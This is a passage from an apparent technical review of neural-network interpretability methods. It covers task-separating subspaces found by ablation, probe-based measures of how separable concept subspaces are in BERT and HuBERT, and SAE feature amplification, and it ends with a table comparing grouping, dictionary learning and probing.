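For two tasks, A and B, they trained Q together with two linear readouts so that z_A was enough to produce the right output for task A and z_B was enough for task B. The third block contained everything else.

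They restricted the map Q in three ways, each more permissive than the one before. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so the blocks are sets of neurons. An orthogonal map can rotate the space, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces. A general invertible map can also stretch and shear the space, within a limit, so the subspaces don't have to be perpendicular. The most restrictive kind of map that separates two tasks shows how the network organises them.

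To test a division, Saha and colleagues ran the network on new trials and set one block to zero at every time step. They summarised the results as a double dissociation score:

score = min(intended losses) − max(side effects)

The intended losses are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is ablated, and the side effects are the drops when the other task's block is ablated. Negative scores count as zero, so a high score requires both ablations to be damaging and selective.

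The recurrent networks had 256 units and learned 11 tasks. The main comparison used the two tasks mentioned earlier (responding opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two), which have no computation in common:

| Blocks | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A random response would be right about 20% of the time, so two perfectly selective ablations would score somewhat under 0.8. The rotated subspaces in the softplus networks come close to that, at 0.73. Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so the best linear map should score at least 0.73, but the search found one that scored only 0.70. The search evidently doesn't always find the best division, so the true separation may be better than the scores indicate.

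The difference between the softplus and tanh networks fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, which assumes that activations are never negative. Softplus units meet this assumption but tanh units don't, so there is less reason to expect a tanh network's variables to line up with neurons.

The high scores apply only to this pair of unrelated tasks. Saha and colleagues also tested two pairs of tasks that overlap, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the best settings for general linear maps, these pairs scored about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost zero in tanh networks. This is partly reassuring, because it shows that a flexible map can't separate just any pair of tasks. But many of the abilities an auditor cares about probably overlap too.

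A second experiment used tanh networks that saw moving coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Sets of neurons and rotated subspaces both scored close to zero. General linear subspaces separated the tasks clearly:

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
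| The rest | 72% | 72% |

These averages give a score of about 0.28. Reducing each task to guessing without side effects would give 0.37. The last row shows that the remaining block, outside the two modules, also supports both tasks. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.001, and maps that Saha and colleagues trained on shuffled targets scored 0.01, so the maps' flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

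The same networks illustrate the objection that a probe can find information along a direction the network does not need. Linear regression found one direction that predicted the motion signal and another that predicted the colour signal, each explaining more than three-quarters of the variance. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percent.

Neighbour distance minimisation, an unsupervised method, searches only rotations, so it could not have found the motion and colour subspaces, at least in the form that made them separable. Independent component analysis, which is also unsupervised, allows stretching and might do better. Running both methods on these networks would be a good test, because the motion and colour signals varied independently of each other, which is the case these methods handle best.

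Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for meaning and syntax in language models. Their abstract describes these as ablation results, but they mainly tested retrieval. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours within a subspace and counted how many had the same style or content. With a general linear map, neighbours in the style subspace of the vision model Swin Base were 16 times as likely to match the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 for a rotation and 1.1 for sets of neurons. Separation was weak in the ResNet family for every kind of map.

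Retrieval shows which information is prominent in a subspace, much as a probe does. It doesn't show that a model would lose its ability to recognise objects without its content subspace. Saha and colleagues name experiments that test for such effects as a next step.

### Whether concept subspaces can be separated

Does a concept have a subspace of its own at all? Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four measures in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. Each trains a probe either inside the concept's subspace or on what remains after removing it:

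| Measure | Predicted label | Activations used | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept | Inside the subspace | As accurate as with the whole layer |
| Leakage | The concept | Outside the subspace | No better than guessing |
| Purity | Another concept | Inside the subspace | No better than guessing |
| Interference | Another concept | Outside the subspace | As accurate as with the whole layer |

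Naowarat and colleagues first applied the measures to BERT's activations on short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They compared an ordinary linear probe with LEACE, a method that looks for a subspace whose removal stops linear probes from reading a concept. Both found a gender subspace with ideal retention, but the subspaces were different. Removing the probe's subspace left much of the information about gender, while removing LEACE's left almost none.

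The network evidently stores gender redundantly, so there may be no single gender subspace to find. If a concept can also be decoded from outside its subspace, the subspace and the rest of the layer share information about it. The subspace is therefore not a module in the informational sense, however well a probe performs on it.

One subspace can also appear purer than the other. The gender subspace has one dimension, too few to hold 28 professions, so it passes the purity test easily. The profession subspace is larger, and a probe could partly predict gender from it.

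The results were more mixed in HuBERT, a speech model. Several methods found subspaces that captured speech sounds well and contained little information about the speaker. Speaker subspaces were harder to find. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted them on 40 speakers and tested them on 40 new ones, the subspaces retained too little and leaked too much. Using 1,172 speakers helped only slightly. Larger subspaces, of up to 700 dimensions, captured the speaker's identity better but also included more information about the sounds. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it, and it leaked substantially on new data.

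All four measures rely on probes, so they don't test whether the model uses the subspaces. Mueller and colleagues ran that kind of test on SAE features. By correlation, the features looked well separated, with most responding to a single concept, although reading a concept well generally required about ten features. They then amplified the feature most correlated with each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and measured the effect on all the values.

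Amplifying a feature usually strengthened its own value but also affected unrelated ones. The ratio of the intended effect to the sum of the effects on other values averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Each sum included roughly eight other values, so a typical single side effect was probably smaller than the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average.

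More surprisingly, the features hardly interacted. Amplifying two together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Two parts can therefore change the same behaviour without interfering with each other. For methods that look for independent subspaces, this means that independence in the activations doesn't guarantee that each part has a separate function.

Mueller and colleagues amplified features to five times their highest normal value, which may cause side effects that smaller changes would not. They measured the effects with a probe on the final layer, so the results show changes in what can be read there, not in the text the model writes.

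### The three approaches side by side

The table compares the approaches as researchers have used them so far. Supervised subspaces belong with probing because they need labels.

| | Grouping by shared information | Sparse dictionary learning | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Activations | Activations | Activations and labels |
| Output | Groups of neurons, or subspaces | Thousands of directions, few of them active at once | A classifier or subspace for a chosen property |
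| Labels needed | None, but someone has to name the groups | None, but someone has to name the directions | A labelled dataset for each property |
| Cost for one layer | About 2 hours for 4,096 neurons at a millisecond per pair, or 8 hours on an H100 GPU for subspaces in a model with 2 billion parameters | About 12 hours on an A100 GPU for a model of similar size | Usually little computation for a linear probe, plus the work of labelling |
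| Causal evidence | Patching subspaces separated remembered facts from copied ones, but the two MI-based systems for grouping neurons reported no ablation of their groups | Removing an entry often changes the expected output, but amplifying one also affects other concepts | Removing supervised subspaces separated unrelated tasks in recurrent networks, but removing directions that predict a variable can have almost no effect |
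| Typical failure | Groups neurons that repeat each other or have a common cause, and misses those that work jointly | Splits one variable over many entries, which can differ between training runs | Reads information the network doesn't use, and misses properties nobody thought to label |
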